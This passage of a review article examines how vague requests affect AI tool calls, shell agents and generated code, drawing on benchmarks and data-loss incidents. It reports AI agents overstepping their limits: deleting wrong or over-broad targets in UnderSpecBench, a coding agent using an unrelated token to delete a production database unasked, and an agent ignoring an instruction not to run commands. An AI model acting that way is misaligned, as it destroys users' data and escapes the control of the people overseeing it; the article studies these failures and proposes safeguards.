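| Before training | 41.5% | 17.1% | 35.0% |
| Simple reward | 5.7% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| TRUST | 17.8% | 5.1% | 45.5% |
| Prompting method (SAGE) | 0.0% | 8.9% | 19.0% |

The simple reward nearly eliminated unsupported calls, but the model answered from memory more often and passed fewer conversations. SAGE, which uses no training and asks the user when it is uncertain about a call, shows a similar trade-off. A developer who measured only unsupported calls would choose SAGE, even though it passed the fewest conversations with a missing value. However, those pass rates come from the BFCL grader, which gives no credit for asking the user a question.

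The simple reward also made the model's confidence less useful. Before training, the model was usually less confident in its wrong decisions than in its right ones. The confidence distributions for right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5% before training, 70.2% after training with the simple reward, and 35.3% after training with TRUST. An application that asks the user whenever the model is uncertain would therefore work much worse after training with the simple reward. These results cover small models and come from the researchers who designed TRUST.

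Zhao and colleagues intervened without any training, using software that flagged a call if it used an unavailable function or passed a value the model hadn't received. In one version, the software then told the model not to call a tool on that turn. This raised some models' refusal rates by up to 36 percentage points, but pass rates fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. The software often flagged turns when the model was right to call a tool, and this happened in 87% of the conversations that passed without the intervention but failed with it.

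In the other version, the software acted only on the turn when the model should have asked or refused, and it replaced the flagged call with a fixed reply. Pass rates rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13 points. But the software used the benchmark's labels to identify that turn. Real applications have no such labels, so they would need another way to recognize an invented call before they could stop it.

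### Choosing values instead of writing them

An application can also prevent a model from writing values at all. The agents in *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) turn each argument of a tool call into a multiple-choice question. A program collects the numbers, names and file paths in the user's request, adds any values listed in the schema, and offers them as options along with "not specified". A decision model, which writes no text, then chooses by giving each option a probability. If a required value is missing, the program shows the user the argument's name and description and waits for an answer. It sets an optional argument only if the values in the request reach a probability of 0.7.

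Every argument in this system has an escape value, or the program can at least report the argument as missing, and ordinary code determines what happens next. This avoids the main weakness in *PhantomFill*, where the models had to notice the gap, use the escape value and still produce a complete form.

Tzanis and Klontzas compared six of these agents with nine open-weight language models, each with and without a reasoning mode, on requests to 157 biomedical tools. The language models invented at least one value in 5.5 to 19.7% of their calls. The researchers' own agents invented none in 10,888 calls, but this follows from the design and the scoring, since any option the program offered counted as legitimate. The agents could still choose the wrong option. The best one handled 93.9% of the main requests entirely correctly, compared with 91.3% for the best language model, a much smaller difference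 than one might expect from the rates of invented values.

Another 174 requests left out a required value. Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning made up the value in 62.1% of them, and even the most accurate language model did so in 27.6%. Reasoning helped eight of the nine models. Averaged over all nine, the share of requests with an invented value fell from about 38% without reasoning to 13% with it. Some of that decline came from models making fewer calls of any kind.

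The researchers also report that their agents handled 86.2 to 93.7% of these requests correctly, while no language model managed more than 5.7%. This comparison is unfair to the language models, because a model had to call the right tool and leave the required argument empty to count as correct. A model that asked the user for the value in an ordinary message, which is what most people would want, was marked as failing. The researchers also built both the winning agents and the test. The language models were all small enough to run on one graphics card, so the results don't show how leading commercial models would do.

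The 5.5 to 19.7% also includes both serious and harmless errors. Most of the invented values were settings, options and file paths that the user hadn't stated. A made-up path may lead to the wrong patient's scan, while a made-up training setting is more like an unstated timeout, which somebody has to choose.

Invented parameter names were much less common. Only three of the nine models used any, in at most 53 calls out of more than a thousand, and none called a tool that didn't exist. With the interface in the prompt, these models usually got the names right and made their mistakes in the values.

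### Five ways to handle a missing value

The person who designs a tool decides what a model can do when it lacks a value.

| Design | What can happen without a value | Suitable for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional field | The model leaves it out | Filters and extra details | The model fills it anyway, or the software misreads the blank |
| Default | The software uses a value that a person chose | Timeouts, page sizes | Nobody notices when the default is wrong |
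| Closed list | The model picks a listed value | Short, stable sets of names | A real but wrong choice |
| Escape value | The model reports the gap | Forms that run unattended | The model doesn't use it |
| Way to ask | The user supplies the value | The object to delete, the person to pay | Nobody answers, or the agent asks too often |

A model doesn't have to invent a value for an optional field, but this helps only if the software handles a missing value safely. If `delete_backup` treated a missing `env` as "every environment", a model that left it out would cause more damage than one that guessed. Models also don't always leave optional fields blank. The open-weight models in *PhantomFill* could have used null for the themes and the representative reaction, but they filled in both.

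A default works well when any sensible value will do and the user can see which one applied, but not when the value identifies something. A default of "staging" for `env` would protect production, but a user who wanted to delete a production backup might lose a staging backup instead. Tzanis and Klontzas have their program omit any value that equals the documented default, so the tool's maintainer can later change the default in one place.

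There is strong evidence that closed lists help against invented ids, though Chethan tested only clear questions. If the right answer might not be on the list, the designer should add an escape value. *PhantomFill* recommends one for every required list of this kind, and a simple program could search a company's schemas for lists that lack one. Adding one takes almost no effort, but its effect depends on the model. GPT-5.5's invention rate fell from 100% to zero, while most of the open-weight models barely changed. A developer can test a model by sending it a few dozen requests that have no answer and counting how often it uses the escape value.

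The receiving program also needs a rule for the escape value. If `delete_backup` receives `env="unknown"`, it should delete nothing and return a message telling the model to ask for the environment. In the support-ticket test, Opus did something similar without being told to, returning valid JSON in its own format with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. This broke the required schema, but a developer could easily write a program to handle it.

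Asking the user is the only one of the five designs that obtains the missing information. It makes most sense when a wrong value would do serious damage and only the user knows the right one, as with a deletion (agents that run destructive shell commands face the same choice). It makes less sense for a page size, because users who have to answer many trivial questions may start approving whatever the agent suggests. The results on BFCL show that a model may not ask even when it can, so an application that deletes things shouldn't leave it entirely to the model to decide whether to ask.

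For `delete_backup`, the application could save the ids returned by an earlier call to list the backups and reject any other id, with a message telling the model to list the backups or ask the user. This check would stop "BOND-1" and every other made-up id, works with any model, and doesn't require judging what the user meant. But if the list contains last night's backups from both staging and production, the model can still pick the wrong one, so the application would have to ask the user which backup to delete.

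## Shell and infrastructure commands under underspecified instructions

The designer of a tool such as `delete_backup` decides in advance what it can delete and when it has to ask. An agent with shell access can run any program on the machine, so it has to make those decisions itself each time.

Suppose a user tells an agent, "the staging disk is full, clear out the old backups". The agent lists `/backups/staging` and finds 500 daily backups. It could then do any of the following.

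| What the agent does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Runs `find /backups/staging -type f -mtime +30 -delete` | Deletes every file that nobody has changed for more than 30 days |
| Sorts the files by date and runs `rm` on all but the newest five | Leaves less than a week of backups |
| Runs `mv /backups/staging/2025-* /archive/` | Moves last year's backups, but frees no space if `/archive` is on the same disk |
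| Lowers the retention period in the backup settings to 30 days | Deletes old backups tonight and every night from now on, including production's if both environments share the settings |

This is an ambiguous execution path. Each of these fits the request, but they leave the system in very different states.

All four commands can finish with an exit status of 0, the number a program returns to report success, but this means only that the program carried out the command as written. A command with an invented option usually stops with an error, but these use only real options and file names. The agent may then check the disk, find plenty of free space and report that the job is done, even if it has just deleted the user's only backup from before a failed upgrade.

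### How UnderSpecBench varies a request

Ji and colleagues built a benchmark, UnderSpecBench, to measure how often agents make such mistakes. Its 69 families of tasks cover routine software operations, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a staging release or silencing a known alert. Each simplifies a real operation and draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documentation. The tasks that involve destroying data, for example, draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

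The researchers wrote one fully specified request for each family, then varied three properties by swapping phrases:

- Intent has four levels, from a clear statement of the action to a request that barely indicates what the user wants.
- Target also has four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that matches several objects.
- Blast radius (how far the damage from a mistake would spread) has two levels. The request places the operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production system, where a mistake would affect other people and couldn't be undone.

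This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in all. The three properties come from an access control model from NIST, the US standards agency, in which permission depends on the action, the object, the environment and the person asking. The benchmark keeps the person asking the same in every prompt.

Every run of a task starts in an isolated container with the same files, tools and simulated services, and only the wording of the request changes. The agent uses the real versions of lightweight programs such as git, and imitations of those too heavy to run in a container, such as the Kubernetes command-line tool. It can run any command without asking for approval.

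A program compares the state of the system before and after each run, so the score depends on what the agent did, not on what it reported. The researchers specified beforehand which objects the agent should change and which it must leave alone. If the user wants to delete the git branch `fix-login-old`, deleting `fix-login-new` counts as a wrong target, and deleting the right branch with a needlessly destructive command counts as overscope. A run is a safe success only if the agent performs the intended action and makes neither mistake.

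### How often the agents overstepped

Ji and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses, the programs that run a model's commands and return the results. The harnesses were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and OpenCode, which works with models from several companies.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of acted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
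| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% |

"Overstepped" covers both wrong targets and overscope. The paper's abstract gives the range as 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, but these are percentages of acted runs, in which the agent changed something. Across all runs, the range was 27.0 to 46.3%.

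When they acted, DeepSeek-v4 and Haiku in Claude Code overstepped equally often, but DeepSeek acted far more often and so did more damage overall. It also had the highest rate of safe success and would rank first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

### Vague targets, vague intentions and warnings of damage

The next table combines all five pairs and compares the two ends of each scale. The first column of figures gives shares of all runs, and the others give shares of the runs in which the model acted.

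| | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Overscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent stated fully | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent at its vaguest | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained system | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared or production system | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

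A vague target did the most harm. Safe success fell from 67.9% to 8.6%, partly because of the test design. The scoring accepts only one intended object, and when the request doesn't identify it, an agent that acts can hit it only by guessing. The drop in the first column tells us more about the agents' caution. They acted in 70.9% of runs when they knew the target and still acted in 59.5% when they mostly couldn't know it. By these figures, overstepping rose from about 23% of all runs to about 54%.

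Naming the exact target prevented most wrong-target errors, but agents still exceeded the task's scope in almost a third of the runs in which they acted. In most of those runs, they changed the right object too broadly or too destructively. Even with an exact name, an agent therefore still needs a limit on how it may carry out the task.

Vague intent did less harm. If only one object fits the request, an agent can often work out what the user wants done with it.

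Blast radius made almost no difference to whether the agents acted or how well. Refusals rose from 0.5% of runs to 1.0%. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents respond to missing information but not to the damage a command could do. That is probably right for these agents, since all five pairs showed the same pattern, but the test was weak. Blast radius had only two levels, and only the warning in the request changed between them, not the files or tools. The vaguer levels of intent also added hints of a production system, so some requests labelled as contained may have carried a warning too.

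DeepSeek-v4 also has more weight in the combined figures because it contributed more scored runs than the other pairs. The five action rates average 57% when weighted equally, compared with about 65% in the combined figures.

### When the agents asked

An agent that doesn't act may ask a question, refuse, or stop after an analysis or a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing). Ji and colleagues had another model sort the agents' final messages into these groups. A human reviewer agreed with that model's labels in 85 of 100 cases and found seven others unclear. Refusals were rare, at most 2.5% of runs for any pair.

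Haiku asked a question in 38.3% of all runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini's rate varied much more with the harness, from 10.5% in OpenCode to 31.8% in Codex. The researchers suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by providing a separate tool for it, but they didn't test this. They recommend choosing a harness with such a tool.

The results for Codex-5.1-mini give only weak support for that advice. In Codex, the model asked three times as often but overstepped about as often, in 32.6% of all runs compared with 32.2%. Safe successes fell by about ten percentage points, and stops after an analysis or dry run fell by seven. The extra questions seem mostly to have replaced correct actions and harmless stops, though a question is more useful than a silent stop.

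Agents asked clarifying questions more often as the target became vaguer, but the pattern was less regular as the intent became vaguer. In the vague-intent runs, Haiku in Claude Code asked 30% of the time at the clearest level, 63% at the third and 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent naturally asks when the target is missing, because it can list the candidates and ask which one the user means. With a very vague request, it has no such list.

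Nobody answered the questions, and a run that ended with a question didn't count as a safe success. So the benchmark can't measure how often an answer would have led to the right action.

### Single objects and shared controls

The kind of system also affected the results. Deleting a branch or closing an issue changes one object, so a mistake usually affects only that object. A setting for traffic, alerts or log retention may apply to many objects. For example, an agent trying to shorten the retention period for one noisy debug log may edit a rule that covers every log in the company.

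Ji and colleagues divided their tasks into nine groups. In the seven that mostly involve single objects, the overscope rate ranged from 14.4% for managing issues and similar records to 37.6% for editing a project's dependencies. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Safe success fell to 16.6% and 12.6% in those two groups, respectively.

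The agents thus did worst on systems where an error has the widest effects. The cause is less certain, because the groups contain different tasks and the researchers decided by hand what each task allowed. Someone else might accept a broader change to a shared setting as necessary. The infrastructure figure is especially uncertain because the paper lists seven tasks in that group but counts only three in its discussion of limitations.

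### Limits of the benchmark and evidence on newer models

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and all three models are older than the leading ones of autumn 2026. The agents also worked without human approval, in a simplified environment. A real company may have notes, colleagues and past conversations that show which "old one" the user means, and many users would see a risky command before it ran. The percentages describe how unsupervised agents respond to deliberately vague requests, so they don't measure how often a company will lose data.

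For newer models, the main evidence comes from system cards, the reports developers publish alongside their models. OpenAI's February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex has a section on avoiding actions that destroy data. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the card, welcomes a rise in the avoidance score from 66% to 76% across versions. It adds that OpenAI trained the model not to undo users' edits and reinforced this with extra instructions.

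Later models haven't improved steadily. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though rates remained low. According to Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog post that quotes the card, OpenAI attributes this partly to the model assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. In one internal case, the model deleted virtual machines 5, 6 and 7 when the request named different machines, including 1 and 2. The request already identified its targets by number, so a clearer one might not have helped. After the release, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, recorded users' reports of such deletions.

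OpenAI reports that potentially destructive actions became significantly less likely in browsing and office settings with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Anthropic likewise reports far fewer reckless and destructive actions with Claude Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7 in the newer model's card. But Anthropic also reports, in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that the model still sometimes took such actions in its own tests.

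Each developer chose its own tests and compared its model mainly with earlier models. The cards suggest that the newest models are more careful than their predecessors, but they don't give rates comparable to UnderSpecBench's. A direct comparison would require running the same 2,208 prompts on the newer models.

### The PocketOS deletion

Ji and colleagues present the PocketOS deletion as a case in which the instruction didn't enforce its own limits. The published accounts suggest the instruction was only part of the problem. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model than the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the benchmark. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026) dates the deletion to April 24.

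Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). According to the post, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that two credentials didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at the company's hosting provider, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token (a password for programs) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request that named a volume by its id. That volume held the production database. Deleting it took nine seconds and also erased the backups that Railway stored with it.

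Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without reading Railway's documentation on the subject or checking whether the two environments shared the volume.

This reply is the only direct evidence of what the agent assumed, but it is weak because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question that implied a mistake. Such an explanation may not match whatever produced the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026) also advises caution, because part of the account comes from the chatbot. The request that Crane published contained a volume id but no environment, so nothing in it limited the deletion to staging.

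The agent also quoted a rule it had been given against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane takes this as proof that the agent ignored its safety rules, but the rule literally covers only git, not a hosting provider's API. Most engineers would understand that they shouldn't delete a database either, but an agent that assumes anything not explicitly prohibited is allowed might not.

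Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026). He agrees with Crane that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but disagrees about the token. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. This token had access to the whole account, and he concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the narrower choices obvious.

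Their accounts conflict less than they seem to. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but the only limits Abdelwahab mentions on what a program can do are for apps that log in on a user's behalf. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database, but one limited to production, where a company would normally manage its customers' domains, might still have allowed the deletion.

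The missing instruction and the excess permissions can be separated by asking what each possible change would have done.

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The user says to stop and report any credential problem | Prevents the deletion if the agent obeys |
| The project rules prohibit every kind of unrequested deletion | Prevents it if the agent obeys |
| The token works only in staging | Railway rejects the request |
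| The token can only manage domains | Railway rejects the request |
| Railway delays every deletion by 48 hours | The deletion begins, but the company can undo it |

The first two changes depend on the agent following instructions. Crane cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. The other three changes work regardless of what the agent assumes.

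Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had posted *PostgresSQL Volume lost* on Railway's support forum. One of the customer's services couldn't start because it had two volumes in the same place. The customer deleted one through the API to resolve the conflict, but that volume held the production data. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the delay applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

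After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to its API. Crane had first restored a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered the missing data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also reports.

### When the request was clear

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that they had lost 48,218 files while using Claude Code. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals untouched. The Reddit post has since disappeared, so the details rest on the developer's account and the press coverage of it.

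Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. In the last one, the agent had to replace an old test copy of the project, which contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to other folders. These junctions pointed to the developer's live files. As Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* (2026) explains, the agent wrote a Python cleanup script that was meant not to follow symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but the safeguard didn't recognize junctions because they are not symbolic links. The script followed them and deleted the live files as well as the test copy.

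It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) and the Czech report. The deleted files included most of the project's git history, and the developer had no copy on another machine.

The user had specified what the agent should do and what it must not touch. The agent got a fact about the file system wrong, one it could have checked. Asking "Shall I delete the old test copy?" wouldn't have helped, because the correct answer was yes.

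Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (2026) describes another loss, caused by a programming mistake. Sebastien Guillemot had asked for a script to clean up temporary files. Claude tested whether the script's safeguard would recognize his home directory as dangerous to delete, and the safeguard did. But the test's final cleanup step reused the same variable name, so it deleted the home directory. Guillemot later recovered most of his data.

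In each of these incidents, an agent deleted something the user needed, but the causes differ. A more precise request would help mainly when the agent doesn't know what the user wants, as with "the old one". It would do little about a junction or a reused variable.

### Asking, approving and blocking

Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. This doesn't mean users are careless, since most of the commands may well deserve approval, but Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for offering a mode with fewer requests.

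It therefore makes sense to require human approval only for commands that destroy data or change shared systems, and to describe the command's effects in the approval request. The PocketOS request identified its target only by an id beginning "3d2c42fb", which most people would not recognize. A useful request would have included the database's name, the fact that it belonged to production, and a warning that the backups would be deleted with it. To produce that request, the harness or the hosting provider would have to look up the volume instead of repeating the agent's description.

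Crane argues that the agent must not be able to give the confirmation itself, and suggests confirming by text message or email. He also suggests typing the volume's name, but this protects against an agent only if a person has to do it somewhere the agent can't reach. If the API only required the name as another argument, the agent could look it up and supply it.

A preview can reveal mistakes that asking a question would not. Before deleting the old test copy, the cleanup script could have counted the files to be removed. A count of 55,550 for a folder with 7,332 ordinary files would have been a strong sign of a mistake. The preview would have to search the folders exactly as the deletion does, because a count that stopped at the junctions would have shown the expected number.

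Ji and colleagues recommend training models to ask when a request is unclear and to be more cautious when an action can't be undone. They also want the operating system to intercept dangerous commands, so that protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment. These blocks are easiest to define when it's clear where the agent is allowed to make changes. The developer who lost 48,218 files had asked the agent to work only on copies, so it only needed to read the originals. If it had run under an account with read-only access to the live folder, Windows would have blocked the deletion of the originals, even through a junction.

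## How the detail of a task description changes functional correctness

In the tests by Ji and colleagues, shell agents made far fewer mistakes when the request named the exact target. Other researchers have varied the detail in prompts for ordinary programs and tested the results. They usually report pass@1, the share of tasks whose first generated program passes all the tests. A program can fail because the model misread the request, chose a bad algorithm or invented a parameter, and each of these failures lowers pass@1 equally.

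### From a bare signature to a full description

In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) prepared 41 prompts for each of 284 programming problems. The least detailed prompt contains only the function's signature and any code it depends on. In the most detailed, GPT-4.1 describes a correct solution step by step. The other 39 are shortened versions of the most detailed prompt: seven summaries of 10 to 200 words, 16 versions that keep 20 to 80% of the paragraphs, and 16 that leave out a block of sentences. A 100-word summary has more detail than a 50-word one, but neither is clearly more or less detailed than a version that keeps 40% of the paragraphs. The prompts are therefore only partially ordered by detail, and the method is called PartialOrderEval.

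The problems include the 164 short Python functions of HumanEval and 120 scientific tasks in C++ from the ParEval benchmark. Half of the ParEval tasks use OpenMP, which divides a calculation among several processor cores. Eight open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, each wrote one program per prompt. The table gives pass@1 for one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Description in the prompt | HumanEval | ParEval with OpenMP |
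|---|---|---|
| None, only the signature | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| The benchmark's own | 86.6% | 66.7% |
| 200-word summary | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Fullest | 86.0% | 96.7% |

On HumanEval, short descriptions brought most of the gain in correctness. The model solved 79.9% of the problems with a 50-word summary, and it did slightly worse with the fullest description than with a 200-word summary. Zi and colleagues suggest that too much text may confuse the model, but the difference is only about ten problems, and the model wrote only one program for each.

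On the OpenMP tasks, the model kept improving up to the fullest description. But detail didn't make up for a weak model. With 80% of the description's paragraphs, the 14-billion-parameter model led the 1.5-billion one by 16 points on HumanEval and by 34 on the OpenMP tasks.

A high score like 96.7% was partly guaranteed, because the researchers checked the fullest prompts with this same model and rewrote or regenerated the 19 of 60 OpenMP prompts that didn't work well enough.

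GPT-4.1 also had access to the correct solution. One ParEval task asks for the running total of a list, so that 1, 7, 4 becomes 1, 8, 12. The benchmark's own description defines the result completely and gives an example. The 25-word summary instead explains the method, which is to divide the list into chunks, add up each chunk, then adjust the partial sums. This helps a model that would otherwise fail to parallelize the calculation, but it doesn't clarify what the user wants. Much of the gain on ParEval probably comes from this kind of help. The rise on HumanEval from 28% to about 80% better reflects the effect of filling gaps in the specification, since a function signature alone often doesn't define the task.

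To find out which details matter, Zi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label what each summary contained. Nearly all the summaries stated the goal, whatever their length. Longer ones more often specified the input and output, the handling of edge cases (such as an empty list), and the steps of the solution. The study shows only that these three kinds of detail became more common as scores rose, although its abstract calls them the key drivers of improvement. The researchers did not test removing the edge cases while keeping the rest, but they recommend such a test. For now, these three kinds of detail are a reasonable guide to what to write first.

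### The same deletion on two benchmarks

Less detail in a task description doesn't always lower the score. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) changed task descriptions in three ways and gave them to ten models, from CodeLlama-7B to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. One HumanEval task, for example, asks for a function called `intersperse` that inserts a number between every two consecutive elements of a list. The first change removes a constraint, so the task only says to insert the number "into the input list". The second makes the wording vaguer, renaming the function `place_between` and calling the elements "neighboring entries". The third only adds typos and damages the formatting.

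The researchers also changed 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench in these ways. The table shows the average change in pass@1, in percentage points.

| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing errors and damaged formatting | −1.5 | −0.4 |

The average drops on LiveCodeBench are small partly because several of the models could solve few of its problems in the first place. CodeLlama-7B started at 8.1%, so its score could not fall far. GPT-5-mini started at 52.5% and dropped 4.0 points when a constraint was missing from the task description.

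A small net change in a model's score can also hide many changes in individual results. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks with the original descriptions. Someone then deletes a line from each description, after which 12 of those 50 programs break and 11 others start to work. The model now solves 49 tasks, so its score has dropped by only one point, although 23 outcomes have changed.

Making a task description less detailed can break programs that were correct and repair ones that were not. Removing one constraint from each LiveCodeBench problem broke 105 of GPT-5-mini's programs and repaired 65. Across all ten models, vaguer wording broke 430 programs and repaired 411, while a missing constraint broke 387 and repaired 294. On HumanEval, a missing constraint broke about five programs for every one it repaired.

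Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to repetition. A HumanEval description is usually a sentence or two with an example. A LiveCodeBench problem also has input and output formats, limits on the input and several worked examples, which partly repeat one another. In one problem, the model must find the smallest possible sum of a certain kind of array of "distinct positive integers". Without the words "distinct positive", the sum could be arbitrarily low, but the worked examples still give the answers 18 and 3, from which a careful reader could work out that the numbers must be positive.

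Some of the deleted lines also weren't needed. Competition problems often state the largest number that can appear in the input, and a program that handles any number is correct with or without that line. Deleting it shortens the prompt without making it underspecified, because the permitted behaviour stays the same.

Deleting details from LiveCodeBench problems substantially lowers correctness when the program needs those details. For *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two annotators deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems. Six models could ask about the gaps before writing code, but their pass@1 was still 7.8 to 19.8 points lower than with the full descriptions.

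One of their examples supports the explanation based on repetition. The problem begins with a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0, and involves at most 100 operations. The annotators deleted a sentence that guarantees the stack never runs out. The model then wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed. Fang and colleagues treat this as an unresolved ambiguity, but the description still mentioned the 100 cards, so the deleted sentence seems to have been a useful reminder rather than a necessary fact.

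### Misleading wording and memorised answers

Repetition in a description can explain why deleting part of it does little harm, but not why a deletion would repair a program. Akli and colleagues suggest that some words lead a model to a familiar solution that doesn't fit the problem. In one task, the program must find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads, minus the longest path between two cities. With the original description, the model subtracted only the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. When the researchers removed the line limiting a road's length to a billion, the model subtracted the longest path and passed. In their view, the limit and a nearby warning about large numbers had steered the model towards a shortcut.

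They read 54 repairs of this kind by Claude Sonnet 4 and attributed 19 to a constraint that had suggested the wrong algorithm and another 21 to one that had led the model to read the input in the wrong format. These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading prompts and programs after the fact. Testing one would require restoring the deleted line, sampling many programs with and without it, and comparing how often each version passes.

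Misleading cues may not have caused most of the repairs. Akli and colleagues point out that 69 tasks improved in two or more models with vaguer wording, and 27 did with a missing constraint. But if the repairs had fallen at random on the 1,055 tasks, the numbers would have been about 58 and 31. The paper's totals also seem to imply that typing errors and damaged formatting repaired about 296 LiveCodeBench programs, almost exactly as many as a missing constraint did. A typing error can disturb a misleading word too, but a simpler explanation is that many programs were close to the line between passing and failing, so almost any change to the prompt could change the result. The researchers call their study exploratory and accept that some changes in the results may be due to variation in the models' output.

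This result supports removing a line from a task description only when the line adds nothing to the task, which is narrower advice than the paper's title suggests. On LiveCodeBench, removing a requirement at random is about as likely to break a program as to repair it, and on HumanEval breaking the program is much more likely.

Memorised problems complicate all of these results. According to earlier work that Akli and colleagues cite, 8 to 18% of HumanEval overlaps with common training data. A model that has seen a problem may recall a requirement that is missing from the prompt, which makes the omission look less harmful than it would be for a new task. The model may also rely on the function's name to recall the solution. When the researchers paraphrased only the text, Claude Sonnet 4's score on HumanEval rose by 0.6 points. When they also renamed the functions, it fell by 7.3 points from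 that higher score. The drop fits memorisation, but the original name `intersperse` is also more informative than its replacement, `place_between`, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. LiveCodeBench uses newer problems to reduce the risk, although Fang and colleagues warn that commercial models may have seen those too.

Few of the failures on HumanEval can have involved invented parameters. Before the changes, an average of 95.6% of the programs ran without crashing. After the loss of a constraint, 95.4% still did, although pass@1 had fallen by nearly 12 points. A call to a function or parameter that doesn't exist would normally have crashed. The models mostly wrote programs that ran and did the wrong thing. HumanEval also gives them little opportunity to invent an interface, because its tasks need only basic Python, which every model knows well. (Nor do its tests check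 whether a program is secure, which is the purpose of prompts that state security rules.)

### Three levels of context for a car's wipers

Both kinds of error appear when models write code for an unfamiliar interface. In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for a Python program that turns off a car's windshield wipers when the hood is open. The program had to use a particular vehicle library and two signal names from a published standard, one for the hood and one for the wipers. The researchers tried three prompts and sent error messages back to the model for up to four rounds of repair.

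With a single sentence as the prompt, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex all invented signals that don't exist, and none of them produced a working program. Adding a list of 20 real signals to the prompt eliminated the invented signals, but still no program worked. The models chose the wrong one of two similar entries, setting `Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.Wiping.System.Mode` when the task needed `Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.Wiping.Mode`. They also still invented parts of the vehicle library, such as an import called `SDVClient`, because the list covered only the signals.

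The most detailed prompt added a code skeleton with the correct imports and two gaps to fill. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 succeeded after one round of repair and GPT-4o after two. Codex never succeeded, and eventually returned a message that the task was impossible with the signals provided. The other seven models, all small enough to run locally, produced nothing useful with any of the prompts.

Each addition thus removed the errors its information covered, which fits what Jain and colleagues found with lists of arguments. But a model given a list of names can also replace an invented signal with a real one that has the wrong effect. In a car, the invented signal would be the safer mistake, since the program would stop with an error instead of changing a setting that nobody meant to change.

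The study covers one task and reports one series of attempts per model and prompt, and all the models are now old, so it can't show how often such errors happen. Its score, which starts at 1 and loses 0.1 or 0.2 for each kind of mistake, is also rather arbitrary, so the working programs are the clearest result.

### What models gain by asking

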